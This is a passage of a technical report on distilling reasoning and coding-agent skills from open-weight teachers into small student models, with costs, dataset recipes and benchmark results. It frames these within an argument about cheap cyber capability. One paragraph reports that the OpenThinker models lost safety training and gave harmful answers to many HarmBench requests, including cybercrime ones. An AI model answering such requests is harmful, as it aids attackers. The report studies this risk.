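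Muennighoff and colleagues reported scores with and without budget forcing, so its effect is easy to separate from that of distillation. Fine-tuning on the traces raised the number of AIME problems the model solved from 8 to 15, and budget forcing added 2 more. On MATH-500, fine-tuning added 8.6 points and budget forcing added 0.4. On GPQA, the gains were 7.6 and 3.0 points.

The s1 group also showed accuracy rising steadily as the model was allowed to reason for longer, much like the curves OpenAI had shown for o1. Wu argues that most of this rise comes from cutting the reasoning short. Forcing a model to answer early lowers its accuracy, which then recovers as the limit loosens, up to what the model could do without a limit. Wu got the same kind of curve from two Qwen models that had never trained on reasoning traces.

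Adding "Wait" was much less reliable. s1's score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model switched back and forth between answers to the same problem. A user who doesn't already know the right answer can't tell when to stop. R1's 32B student stayed at 77.8 on AIME after one and two "Waits", and nearly always repeated its previous answer. Wu's test of the other models differed slightly from the s1 method, because he sent the finished answer back with "Wait" attached instead of interrupting the reasoning. Even so, by the s1 group's own figures, budget forcing added only two AIME problems.

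### From card-hours to dollars

The cost of a training run is the number of graphics cards, times the hours they ran, times the hourly rent for one card. Sky-T1 used 8 cards for 19 hours, or 152 card-hours. NovaSky's $450 figure, based on the prices of the cloud company Lambda, equals $2.96 per card-hour, close to the $2.99 in an undated Lambda price list, *On-Demand Cloud*. s1 used 16 cards for 26 minutes, or 6.9 card-hours.

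Rents have gone up since. By October 2026, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed the same type of card at $3.99 an hour.

| Training run | Card-hours | Cost at $2.99 | Cost at $3.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 152 | $454 | $606 |
| s1 | 6.9 | $21 | $28 |
| s1's recipe on all 59,000 examples | 394 | $1,178 | $1,572 |

Three cost figures for s1 circulated in February 2025. The one in headlines was "under $50". In *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1*, Muennighoff told Mauran that this was an estimate based on the running time and the number of GPUs. He told TechCrunch that he could rent the computing power for about $20, as quoted in Bailey (2025), *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model*, and the arithmetic supports that number. Willison, in *S1*, repeated a figure of $6, which would require renting GPUs at 87 cents an hour each, less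 than a third of Lambda's price.

All of these figures cover a single successful training run. They exclude the following:

- Pretraining the base model. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb and chip speed as for R1's students, a 32B model needs about 2.4 million card-hours. That would cost about $7 million at $2.99 an hour, or roughly 350,000 times as much as s1's run.
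- Training the teacher. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1, s1.1's teacher, on top of the cost of its base model.
- Generating and filtering the traces. Google let people use the Gemini model free of charge within daily limits, according to Mauran. At the cent or so per sample that DeepSeek paid for its own data, 59,000 traces would have cost about $730, or 35 times as much as the training run. The s1 group also had two Qwen models attempt every question and a Claude model grade the attempts.
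- Experiments. NovaSky tried 7B and 14B models and got only modest gains. It also trained a 32B model on a few thousand mathematics problems, then saw its AIME score fall from 43.3 to 36.7 when it added easier coding problems, and had to rebalance the mixture with harder ones. The s1 group's run on all 59,000 examples used 57 times as much computing as the final model.
- The researchers' time.

A newcomer can skip some of these expenses because Alibaba gives the base model away and both teams published their traces. Repeating either project therefore costs about as much as the table shows. Applying the method to a new skill means paying for new traces and experiments.

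Reasoning also makes a model more expensive to use. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on 4,618 of QwQ's traces, its average response to an AIME problem grew from 825 tokens to 15,902.

### Why 1,000 examples could be enough

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pretraining, and that fine-tuning only activated this ability. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for training that draws out an ability the model already has.

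This idea helps explain why 1,000 traces were enough. Before fine-tuning, the model typically wrote one short solution and stuck with it. To do better, it had to learn a few habits, such as checking a result, noticing a contradiction and trying another approach, but it didn't have to learn any algebra. These habits appear repeatedly in almost every trace, and each trace contains thousands of tokens, so 1,000 traces give the model millions of predictions to learn from.

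In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, a study led by Nvidia researchers, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, the version without instruction training, on 20 of QwQ's traces, going over them 50 times. The traces contained roughly 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and are unlikely to have added much mathematical knowledge. The model still averaged 17.1% on 256 recent contest problems, compared with 11.7% for a non-reasoning Qwen model that was specialized for mathematics and had more than twice as many parameters.

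Li and colleagues asked which part of a trace does the work. They took the 4,618 correct traces from QwQ and damaged them in different ways. Some changes affected the content of the steps, such as the digits or words like "wait", and others affected how the steps fit together. They trained a fresh student on each version and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

| Traces used for training | Average score |
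|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Same number of traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |
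| All reasoning steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Training on traces with many arithmetic errors did little harm to the student models, but they learned nothing useful from traces with shuffled steps. More than 92% of responses from the student trained on shuffled traces opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", mimicking reconsideration when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

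The claim in the paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content doesn't, is too strong, because a student trained on traces with every digit randomized could barely solve anything. A trace with a wrong final answer may also be mostly right, so training on such traces is a milder test than it sounds. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. Training on wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, but 2.5 of those points come from three AIME problems. The damage from shuffling is better established, because it lowered the score on all four tests.

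Two more results from Li and colleagues fit elicitation. They got similar scores with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here fewer than 5% of the total. They also gave base models many attempts at each problem from an olympiad test. A fine-tuned student did about as well with one attempt as its base model did with 2 to 16, so fine-tuning mainly made the model succeed more consistently on problems it could already solve occasionally, much as Kim and colleagues found for distillation without new knowledge.

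### Evidence that traces also teach

Prompting brought out the ability less well than training did. When Du and colleagues put the same 20 traces into the untrained model's prompt, it scored 5.4%, far below the 17.1% it reached after training on them. They also asked former math contestants to write detailed solutions to 50 problems, then revised these three times to include false starts and second thoughts. Models trained on the human solutions scored about 4 to 6%, compared with 19.3% for 50 traces from QwQ. One possible reason is that QwQ and the student model are both Qwen models, so QwQ's writing style was closer to the student's own. Du and colleagues also noticed that people tend to write up a solution after they have found it, which hides how they searched for it.

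The teacher matters as well, which is hard to explain if training only activates an ability the student already has. Li and colleagues' student scored 33.3 on AIME after learning from 17,000 QwQ traces and 56.7 after learning from 17,000 R1 traces. But its LiveCodeBench score was about the same with either teacher, and s1.1 did no better than s1 on AIME, so a better teacher doesn't always help.

The most persuasive evidence comes from comparing students trained on different numbers of traces. R1's 32B student learned from 800 times as many examples as s1.1, from much the same teacher and a closely related base model, and scored 16 points higher on AIME. The contrast is sharper for Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker base model that solved fewer than 10% of the olympiad problems even with eight attempts each. Training it on 17,000 R1 traces barely improved it, but when DeepSeek trained the same model on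 800,000 samples, the student solved half of AIME 2024. The original model had little ability to draw out, so the student must have learned much of its skill from the samples.

Elicitation therefore seems to explain the first large jump in scores when the base model is already strong. Improving weaker models or reaching higher scores takes far more data. Alibaba had trained its Qwen2.5 models heavily on mathematics and code, which makes them unusually good starting points.

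For step 3 of the argument about cyber capability, this means the last stage of training is cheap when somebody else has paid for a strong base model and a strong teacher. A $20 run can make such a model use its existing skill more reliably. A builder who wants a skill that the base model mostly lacks will probably need many more traces. Neither Sky-T1 nor s1 tested security work. The next projects tested how much a student could improve with larger, more carefully chosen sets of traces.

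## OpenThoughts: how public trace datasets overtook R1's own students

DeepSeek released the models it had distilled from R1 but not the 800,000 samples it trained them on. OpenThoughts, a project of researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, the company Bespoke Labs and other institutions, built public datasets that could replace them. The project used its third dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter model that beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. It also ran more than 1,000 experiments on what makes a set of traces useful, and some of the results bear on how far a cascade can pass on a skill.

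### From 17,000 traces to 1.2 million

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) traces the OpenThoughts series back to Bespoke-Stratos-17K, the set of R1 traces that Bespoke Labs made with Sky-T1's recipe. Bespoke Labs announced the next set, OpenThoughts-114K, as a scaled-up version of that recipe. R1 answered 89,000 math questions, 20,000 coding questions and about 5,000 on science and puzzles, and the builders threw out traces with incorrect math or code.

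OpenThoughts2-1M added more kinds of questions, some of them written by language models, and 600,000 checked samples from OpenR1-Math, a public set from Hugging Face. Training on it produced OpenThinker2-32B, the first model trained on public reasoning data to match R1's 32B student. For OpenThoughts3-1.2M, the project switched teachers from R1 to QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model that had taught Sky-T1. This set contains 850,000 math, 250,000 code and 100,000 science traces.

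The project trained a 7B model on each set, always starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the differences between its four models come mainly from the data:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (2023–24 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base model) | 15.0 | 8.0 | 36.2 | 24.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 14.3 | 12.7 | 27.4 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 29.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 | 44.1 |
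| OpenThinker2-7B | 60.7 | 38.7 | 56.3 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 69.0 | 53.3 | 64.5 | 53.7 |
| R1's 7B student | 51.3 | 38.0 | 48.7 | 33.2 |

The GPQA score for R1's student looks too low. DeepSeek reported 49.1, and Guha and colleagues themselves got 48.8 in a separate experiment with 43 runs. With a score near 49, OpenThinker3-7B's average lead shrinks from 12.4 points to about 11, which is still large.

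### Six choices, tested one at a time

The 2026 conference version of the paper divides dataset creation into six stages. At each stage, Guha and colleagues built a set of 31,600 examples for every option, fine-tuned the same 7B model on each set, and averaged its scores on eight tests of math, code and science. They carried the best option, or one nearly as good that would scale better, into the next stage. That set size, halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, was large enough to show differences between options and small enough to be practical. They held back four more tests until the end so that they couldn't tune the recipe to them.

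| Stage | Example of a comparison | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Find questions | Best and worst of 27 sources of coding questions | 38.8 and 21.6 |
| Mix sources | Best 2 and best 16 coding sources | 41.3 and 36.4 |
| Filter questions | Math questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest answers, and random ones | 41.9 and about 36 |
| Sample answers | 16 answers and 1 answer per science question | 36.2 and 35.0 |
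| Filter answers | Math answers that a GPT model judged correct, and random ones | 40.0 and 41.6 |
| Choose a teacher | QwQ-32B and R1, on coding questions | 44.2 and 42.3 |

The choice of questions mattered most. Asking the teacher each question 16 times made little difference when the total was held at 31,600 traces, but it let the project turn about 75,000 questions into 1.2 million traces.

Filtering out wrong answers didn't clearly help. On the older OpenThoughts-114K, it lowered the 7B model's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised the 32B model's from 62.1 to 64.5. The results may be mixed because teacher models fail most often on hard questions, so the filter also removes some of the most instructive problems.

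A gain found by testing one stage at a time can vanish at a later stage. For example, a student trained on one set of code traces scored 47.3 on GPQA and a student trained on another scored 36.7, but mixing science traces into either set brought the score to 52.7.

The choice of tests also influenced the recipe. All the coding tests used self-contained programming problems, mostly from contests. A student trained on code golf questions, which ask for the shortest possible program, scored 44.4 on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on problems from real software projects scored 15.9. The pipeline therefore excluded the kind of material closest to security work.

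### What 1.2 million traces cost

A sample of 12,000 traces from OpenThoughts3 averaged about 11,600 tokens each, so the whole set holds roughly 14 billion tokens, three times as many as in DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. The student model was trained on it for five epochs. s1's 1,000 traces contain a few million tokens.

Generating the traces with QwQ took 22,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $88,000 at Lambda's October 2026 price. Training OpenThinker3-7B took another 25,000 hours on A100s, an older Nvidia card. s1's final run took 7 H100 hours, although its model is more than four times as large. The OpenThinker3 run needed about 3 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That works out to an average of about 35 trillion operations per second for each A100, roughly a tenth of its peak. The figure is probably low in part because the estimate omits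 some of the computation needed for long texts.

Experiments added about $300 to the cost for each set of 31,600 traces generated through DeepSeek's API, or just under a cent per trace. A newcomer can download the finished data and only has to do the training.

For a student of this size, the extra data was necessary. After training on 1,000 traces, the 7B model scored 22% on the older LiveCodeBench problems, down from 36% before the training. It scored 40% with 10,000 traces and 55% with a million. Weaker base models benefited too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 4.7 to 37.0 on AIME 2024 after training on 100,000 of the traces, whereas 17,000 R1 traces had barely improved a similar model.

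### Why QwQ taught better than R1

Guha and colleagues present QwQ as a weaker model that was the better teacher, but it was only slightly weaker than R1, averaging 64.2 over the 12 tests to R1's 65.3. QwQ did better on both years of AIME and both sets of LiveCodeBench problems, so for math and much of the coding, the project picked a teacher that was at least as good. Much of R1's lead came from science, above all from questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam (JEEBench), where it scored 92.3 to QwQ's 69.9.

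Stronger evidence comes from Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, who paired 11 teachers with 5 students. Each teacher answered the same 5,000 math problems, and the group repeated every pairing three times. These are some of the average scores on four math tests:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student: Qwen3-14B | Student: Llama-3.1-8B | Student: Qwen2.5-7B | Student: Qwen2.5-3B |
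|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 29.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 34.2 |

Here R1 was clearly better at math than QwQ and an 8B model, yet the two smaller Qwen students learned more from either of those than from R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was a poor teacher for every student. Yang and colleagues suspect that students find it harder to learn reasoning from an unfamiliar model family, although R1 worked well enough as a teacher for the Llama student.

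Their explanation is that a good trace should contain steps the student wouldn't usually write but could plausibly have written. They measure this with the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log P_S(t_k)}$$

The rank of a token *t*ₖ is its place when the student's vocabulary is sorted by probability, so the most likely token has rank 1. The denominator is the same penalty that SFT minimizes. If the student gives a token a probability of 5%, the penalty is 3.0, and the ratio is 0.67 if the token ranks second or 3.3 if it ranks tenth. The student has something to learn in both cases, but the second-ranked token is much closer to what it already does. Lower ratios predicted better student performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

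A student can still do well with a poorly matched teacher when data is plentiful. Yan and colleagues' 4B student did very well with gpt-oss-120b as its teacher and about 90 times as many examples, though their training method also differed.

### When a teacher is too strong

Very small students have a more basic difficulty. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 math problems. One version of the data had long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and the other had short solutions from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The scores are averages over five math tests:

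| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with the short solutions than with the long traces. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions raised the 3B student's score to 45.9, higher than either alone. A small model specialized in math had less trouble with long traces, so missing knowledge may be part of the problem. More data also helps. DeepSeek's 1.5B student solved 84% of MATH-500 after training on 800,000 samples.

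Researchers had seen this kind of limit, the capacity gap, before reasoning models existed. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) found that the best teacher was about two and a half times the size of its student. That ratio came from older models and doesn't seem to apply to reasoning traces, since R1 is almost a hundred times the size of the 7B students it taught.

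In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in pretraining, where students of up to 12.6 billion parameters learned from their teachers' token probabilities. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which the students got worse. The teacher's size mattered only because it affected how well the teacher predicted text. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is a difference in learning ability, and that size is only part of it. They also found that distillation saves compute, within limits, when a teacher already exists or will serve several students, but not when someone must train a teacher for a single student. Anyone who uses an open-weight model as the teacher meets the first of these conditions.

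In practice the gap may matter less than these results suggest. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that a stronger teacher solves more problems and so supplies more training data, which often outweighs the poorer fit. It recommends checking that distillation improves the student at all and, if it does, choosing the stronger teacher when two are clearly unequal.

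The length of the reasoning can matter even when two teachers are equally good. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a teacher trained to be concise was as accurate as the ordinary version but lowered a student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. Guha and colleagues found a much larger drop when they cut the self-reflection out of 12,000 traces. The average trace shrank from 11,600 tokens to about 330, and the 7B student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3.

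### Whether a student can pass its teacher

OpenThinker3-7B beat its teacher, QwQ, on only one of the 12 tests, JEEBench, by 72.4 to 69.9. Its average was 9 points below QwQ's. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested students with under a billion parameters on writing summaries, and they also scored below their teachers. One teacher scored 88.6 and its student 75.1. The other teacher scored 68.8 and its student 56.9, which was no better than the same model without distillation.

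On a narrow task, however, a small student can overtake a much larger teacher. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, and it was right 73.9% of the time. They had it answer 2,000 training cases five times each, kept the traces that matched its majority answer, and fine-tuned a Qwen 7B model on them. The student reached 81.9% on new cases, up from 27.1% before training. Using experts' labels to pick the traces raised this only to 82.8%.

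The vote helps explain how the student got ahead, because it let the student learn from better answers than R1 gives on average. If R1's mistakes were independent, the majority of five answers would be right about 88% of the time. Real mistakes overlap, so the true gain is smaller. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of coding, a builder can select correct answers even more reliably.

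### Errors along a cascade

Each OpenThinker model learned directly from R1 or QwQ, not from the previous OpenThinker, so the rise in scores with every generation is weak evidence about repeated distillation.

Li, Yue and colleagues' study includes a baseline whose teacher, "Deepseek-R1-32B", appears to be R1's own 32B student. A 3B Qwen model trained on its traces averaged 33.5, compared with 40.3 for one trained on QwQ-32B-Preview's traces. A 3B Llama model did slightly better with the R1 student's traces, at 33.3 against 32.5. Two small students are too few for a firm conclusion, and differences in writing style could explain the result as well as inherited mistakes could.

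An extra generation of distillation need not do harm. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from larger Qwen3 models, yet it tied with QwQ as the best teacher of the 7B student in Yang and colleagues' study. Cascade builders can also return to the original teacher, because its weights stay public.

Some errors come from the student itself. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, measured how probable each sentence in distilled models' answers was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled model. Many sentences were much more probable under the teacher than under the original student, so the distilled model had probably learned them from the teacher. Others were about equally probable under the teacher and the original student, but distillation had made them more likely. In R1's 7B student, these sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right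 ones, which suggests that distillation can strengthen a small model's bad habits as well as its good ones.

Distilled models can also fail when a problem is changed in trivial ways. OpenThinker-32B almost always solved two versions of a simple logic puzzle but almost never solved another version with the same structure. QwQ was similarly erratic, so the weakness isn't limited to distilled models. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less.

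Safety training eroded more steadily. On HarmBench, a test of 400 harmful requests, including some about cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion, the base model gave fully harmful answers 14.5% of the time. The three OpenThinker models, in order of release, did so 36.8%, 42.8% and 55.5% of the time. Each started from the same base model, so the damage didn't accumulate from one student to the next. Models trained on the newer datasets learned more reasoning but no refusals, much as the Frontier Model Forum had warned might happen with distillation.

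### Students as a starting point for RL

A builder can also improve a student without a better teacher. Nvidia made AceReason-7B by training R1's 7B student with RL on 57,000 problems. In Guha and colleagues' tests, AceReason-7B averaged 52.9 and the original student 42.9, a gain of 10 points, or about 9 if the student's more plausible GPQA score is used. Skywork-7B, made from the same student with 119,000 problems, averaged 51.6. Both came close to OpenThinker3-7B's 55.3, and AceReason-7B beat it on AIME 2024 by 71.0 to 69.0.

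R1's student already solved about half of the AIME problems, so RL had many more successes to reward than it would have with an untrained small model.

### From traces to agents

OpenThoughts (2025) announced its next project, OpenThoughts-Agent, on December 5, 2025. An agent works on a task over many turns. Its training examples are trajectories, which record reasoning, commands to other software and the results. The first release, OpenThinker-Agent-v1, combined SFT on trajectories with RL.

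In June 2026, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger dataset of 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7, an open-weight model. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on them raised its average score across seven agent tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, rose from 29.1% to 54.0%.

The strongest model was again not the best teacher. Students of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest of the five teachers the project compared, averaged 11.9% on three tests, against 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7. One cause may be that OpenAI doesn't show customers its models' full reasoning traces. Asking for more attempts at the same tasks had worked well for OpenThoughts3, but here it stopped helping beyond about 31,600 trajectories, and the project had to write new variations of its tasks.

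RL again depended on prior distillation. Without fine-tuning first, RL raised an 8B model's average score only from 2.7% to 3.6%. After SFT on about 10,000 trajectories, it raised the average from 15.1% to 21.7%. In September 2026, anyone could download the trajectories, 5,000 RL tasks and a range of 8B and 32B models from the Open Thoughts page on Hugging Face.

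## Coding agents trained from open-weight teachers

An agent that repairs software works inside a project for dozens of steps, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Distilling this skill costs more per example than distilling mathematics, but it can still be cheap if someone else has already prepared the projects. In early 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, spent a few thousand dollars training a 32-billion-parameter agent that solved about four fifths as many tasks as its open-weight teacher. Students trained later in the year scored higher, but their teachers improved faster.

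### Why a trajectory costs more than a reasoning trace

A teacher writes a reasoning trace in one pass from the question alone. A trajectory also requires a harness, a program that runs each command the teacher writes, such as a code search, and adds the result to the text. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) calls one complete attempt at a task a rollout. Each rollout ends with a patch, which lists the lines of code to add and delete.

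Coding-agent trajectories are long. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) presents 207,489 of them, published for Nvidia, which average 58 to 131 turns depending on the teacher and harness. At their average turn length, the teacher wrote about 18,000 to 31,000 tokens per task, compared with 5,355 for DeepSeek's R1 samples. The teacher's token count excludes the files and test results that the harness returned.

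The model also has to reread the whole history before each new command. Shen and colleagues estimated that over the 35 calls in a typical trajectory that fits into 32,000 tokens, the teacher writes 7,700 tokens and receives 24,000 tokens of new tool output, but rereads 749,000 tokens. Providers charge much less for text that a model has just processed, but rereading still made up 63% of the price of running GLM-4.5-Air, one of the project's teachers, through its developer Z.ai's API.

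The project also has to run, so builders usually create an environment, a sealed copy of the project with the right version of every library it needs. To check whether a patch works, the environment also needs tests. Many projects fail at this stage. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, started with 729 Python projects and ended up with 306 that installed reliably and passed their own tests.

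### How Ai2 trained SERA without tests

SERA stands for Soft-Verified Efficient Repository Agents. Shen and colleagues wanted a method that a small team could afford, so they dropped the tests and generated their data from 121 public codebases as follows:

1. They pointed the teacher to a random function and told it, vaguely, that the function had a certain type of bug, drawn from a list of 51. The teacher looked around and changed something, often by tidying up code that wasn't really broken.
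2. The teacher turned this attempt into a description of the change, in the style of a request to a software project.
3. In a fresh copy of the project, the teacher tried to make the same change with only the description to go on.
4. A program compared the two patches line by line.

If *P*₁ is the set of changed lines in the original patch and *P*₂ the set in the second attempt, the comparison gives the recall

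$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If the original patch changes ten lines and the second attempt reproduces six of them, *r* is 0.6. This verification is called "soft" because nobody runs the code to see if it works.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the check mattered by training students on trajectories with different minimum values of *r*, including zero. They found no significant difference with up to 7,400 examples, though with three runs per setting they could have missed a small one. They suspect that a student at this stage mostly learns to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, which a failed attempt can also demonstrate. Verified code might become necessary once a student has learned these skills. Li and colleagues' students had also lost little by training on wrong mathematical answers.

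The teacher's reasoning mattered far more. A student trained on 4,200 full trajectories solved 41% of SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. When the trajectories contained only the commands, it solved 23%, about the same as the Qwen3-32B model it started from. This favors open-weight teachers, because closed providers often hide the full reasoning. GLM-4.5-Air was also a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model with similar scores. GLM's student reached 38.5%, compared with 30.0% for a Claude student trained on almost as many examples. Shen and colleagues think GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning partly explains the difference.

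### What each score cost

The table gives the cost of generating trajectories with GLM-4.5-Air and training a student on them. Scores are the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with the agent limited to 32,000 tokens of context.

| Trajectories | Score | Cost with Z.ai's API | Cost with rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-32B) | 24.4 | – | – |
| 400 | 33.5 | $37 | $75 |
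| 1,500 | 38.9 | $138 | $280 |
| 7,400 | 44.0 | $679 | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6 | $1,469 | $2,987 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (teacher) | 50.5 | – | – |

The first nine points cost less than $100, while the last 2.6 cost $790 even at the lower price. In s1, too, a small set of examples brought most of the gain. Shen and colleagues estimate that an earlier project, SkyRL-Agent, spent about $9,200 on RL to reach 39.4%, a score SERA's method reaches for $352 on rented GPUs.

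The best model, SERA-32B, was trained on about 25,000 trajectories generated by a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6. It scored 49.5%, compared with the teacher's 60.8%, and reached 54.2% with twice the context. Shen and colleagues estimate that beating earlier open-source agents costs $2,000, but that estimate isn't for SERA-32B. At their rate of 17 cents per GLM-4.6 trajectory, including training, SERA-32B would cost about $4,300. The true cost is probably higher, because the model trained only on second attempts, and each of those required a first attempt.

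Cost estimates for higher scores are forecasts, and they differ. The paper's introduction gives $9,000 for matching Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model that scored 50.0%, while its appendices give both $7,000 and $23,000 for the same teacher and API. The Decoder's *Allen AI's SERA brings open coding agents to private repos* reports Ai2's range, from $400 to match earlier open-source results to $12,000 to match leading industry models. Ai2 (2026) cited "a few hundred dollars" in a newsletter and added that a single researcher had largely built SERA.

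As with Sky-T1 and s1, these prices exclude the cost of the experiments. Shen and colleagues evaluated 78 experimental conditions three times each. Dettmers (2026), one of the paper's authors, writes that the team had 96 GPUs after its first breakthrough. The team also started with environments from an earlier project, SWE-smith.

After training on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a web framework, the student matched its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, on the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 52.2% of them and the teacher solved 51.2%, a difference within the noise. Shen and colleagues put the cost at $1,300. Qwen's developers had probably already trained the base model on Django's public code. A similar student for Sphinx, a documentation tool, scored six points below the teacher.

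### Stronger teachers and costlier environments

In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to SERA and built tests for every task. AI agents on 64 machines worked through about 572,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and assembled 45,320 environments, each with a script to check whether a patch solved the problem. Building the environments cost $891,000, or about $20 each. Having GLM-4.7 attempt the tasks and selecting the useful results cost another $576,000.

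Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 attempt each task four times and kept successful trajectories only from tasks it solved once or twice. This excluded tasks that were trivial or impossible for the model and left about 13,000 trajectories, at a total cost of about $113 each. A 32B student trained on them scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and a 72B student scored 66.0%.

Some of the advantage over SERA comes from the stronger teacher and longer context, but the environments also helped. When Fu and colleagues trained the same 32B model on trajectories from an older collection of environments, it scored only 50.2%. The difference was much smaller for the 72B model, 63.4% against 66.0%. They published their environments, so others can use them without spending the $891,000 again.

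Environments can also be much cheaper if the builder is less ambitious. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the installation instructions that came with the packages and turned to a language model, GLM-5.3, only when those failed. They spent $11.38 on the model's fees for all 306 projects, not counting computing and staff costs. They wanted to improve a 92B coding model that a large technology company had developed for its own programmers. They used ordinary programming tools to create 5,704 refactoring tasks, which involve reorganizing code without changing what it does. GLM-5.3 solved 86% of them, and 4,572 trajectories passed all checks.

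Nearly all the training tasks involved renaming something, yet the student improved at other kinds of work. Its score on RefactorBench, a test of code reorganization, rose from 43% to 61%.

| Student | Open-weight teacher | Trajectories | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | GLM-4.6 | 25,000 | 24.4 | 49.5 | 60.8 |
| Nvidia's 30B agent | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489 | 51.6 | 61.7 | 80.2 and 72.0 |
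| Fu and colleagues' 32B agent | GLM-4.7 | 13,000 | – | 62.4 | – |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues' 92B model | GLM-5.3 | 4,572 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 95.4 |

These are again SWE-bench Verified scores. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the projects used different harnesses and context lengths, and these also differed between the teacher and student in the last row. The gap in that row is still striking, with the student almost 30 points behind GLM-5.3, which came close to the 96 to 97% scored by the best closed models.

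That result doesn't show how much a student could learn from GLM-5.3, because the student was trained on fewer than 5,000 examples of one narrow kind of work. None of these projects combined a teacher this strong with a large, varied dataset. For now, step 3 of the cyber argument is better supported on cost than on capability. A few thousand dollars can bring a student close to a teacher of moderate ability, but the evidence doesn't yet show that a small student can get close to the frontier.

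Someone who wants a small coding agent may not need to distill one. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 57.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba released ready for use. That is higher than the best result for SERA-32B, which is more than three times as large.

### On-policy distillation

Training on a teacher's trajectories causes exposure bias, which is worse on long tasks. If the student edits the wrong file at step 5, it has to continue from a project state unlike any in its training data. On-policy distillation reduces the problem because the teacher scores the student's own attempt, including its mistakes.

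The mathematics is a small change to the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind SFT, which weights each possible answer by the teacher's probability. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call this the forward version. On-policy distillation minimizes the reverse version, which uses the student's probabilities as weights. For a history *h*, consisting of the task and everything in the trajectory so far, it is

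$$D = \sum_{v} P_S(v \mid h)\,[\log P_S(v \mid h) - \log P_T(v \mid h)]$$

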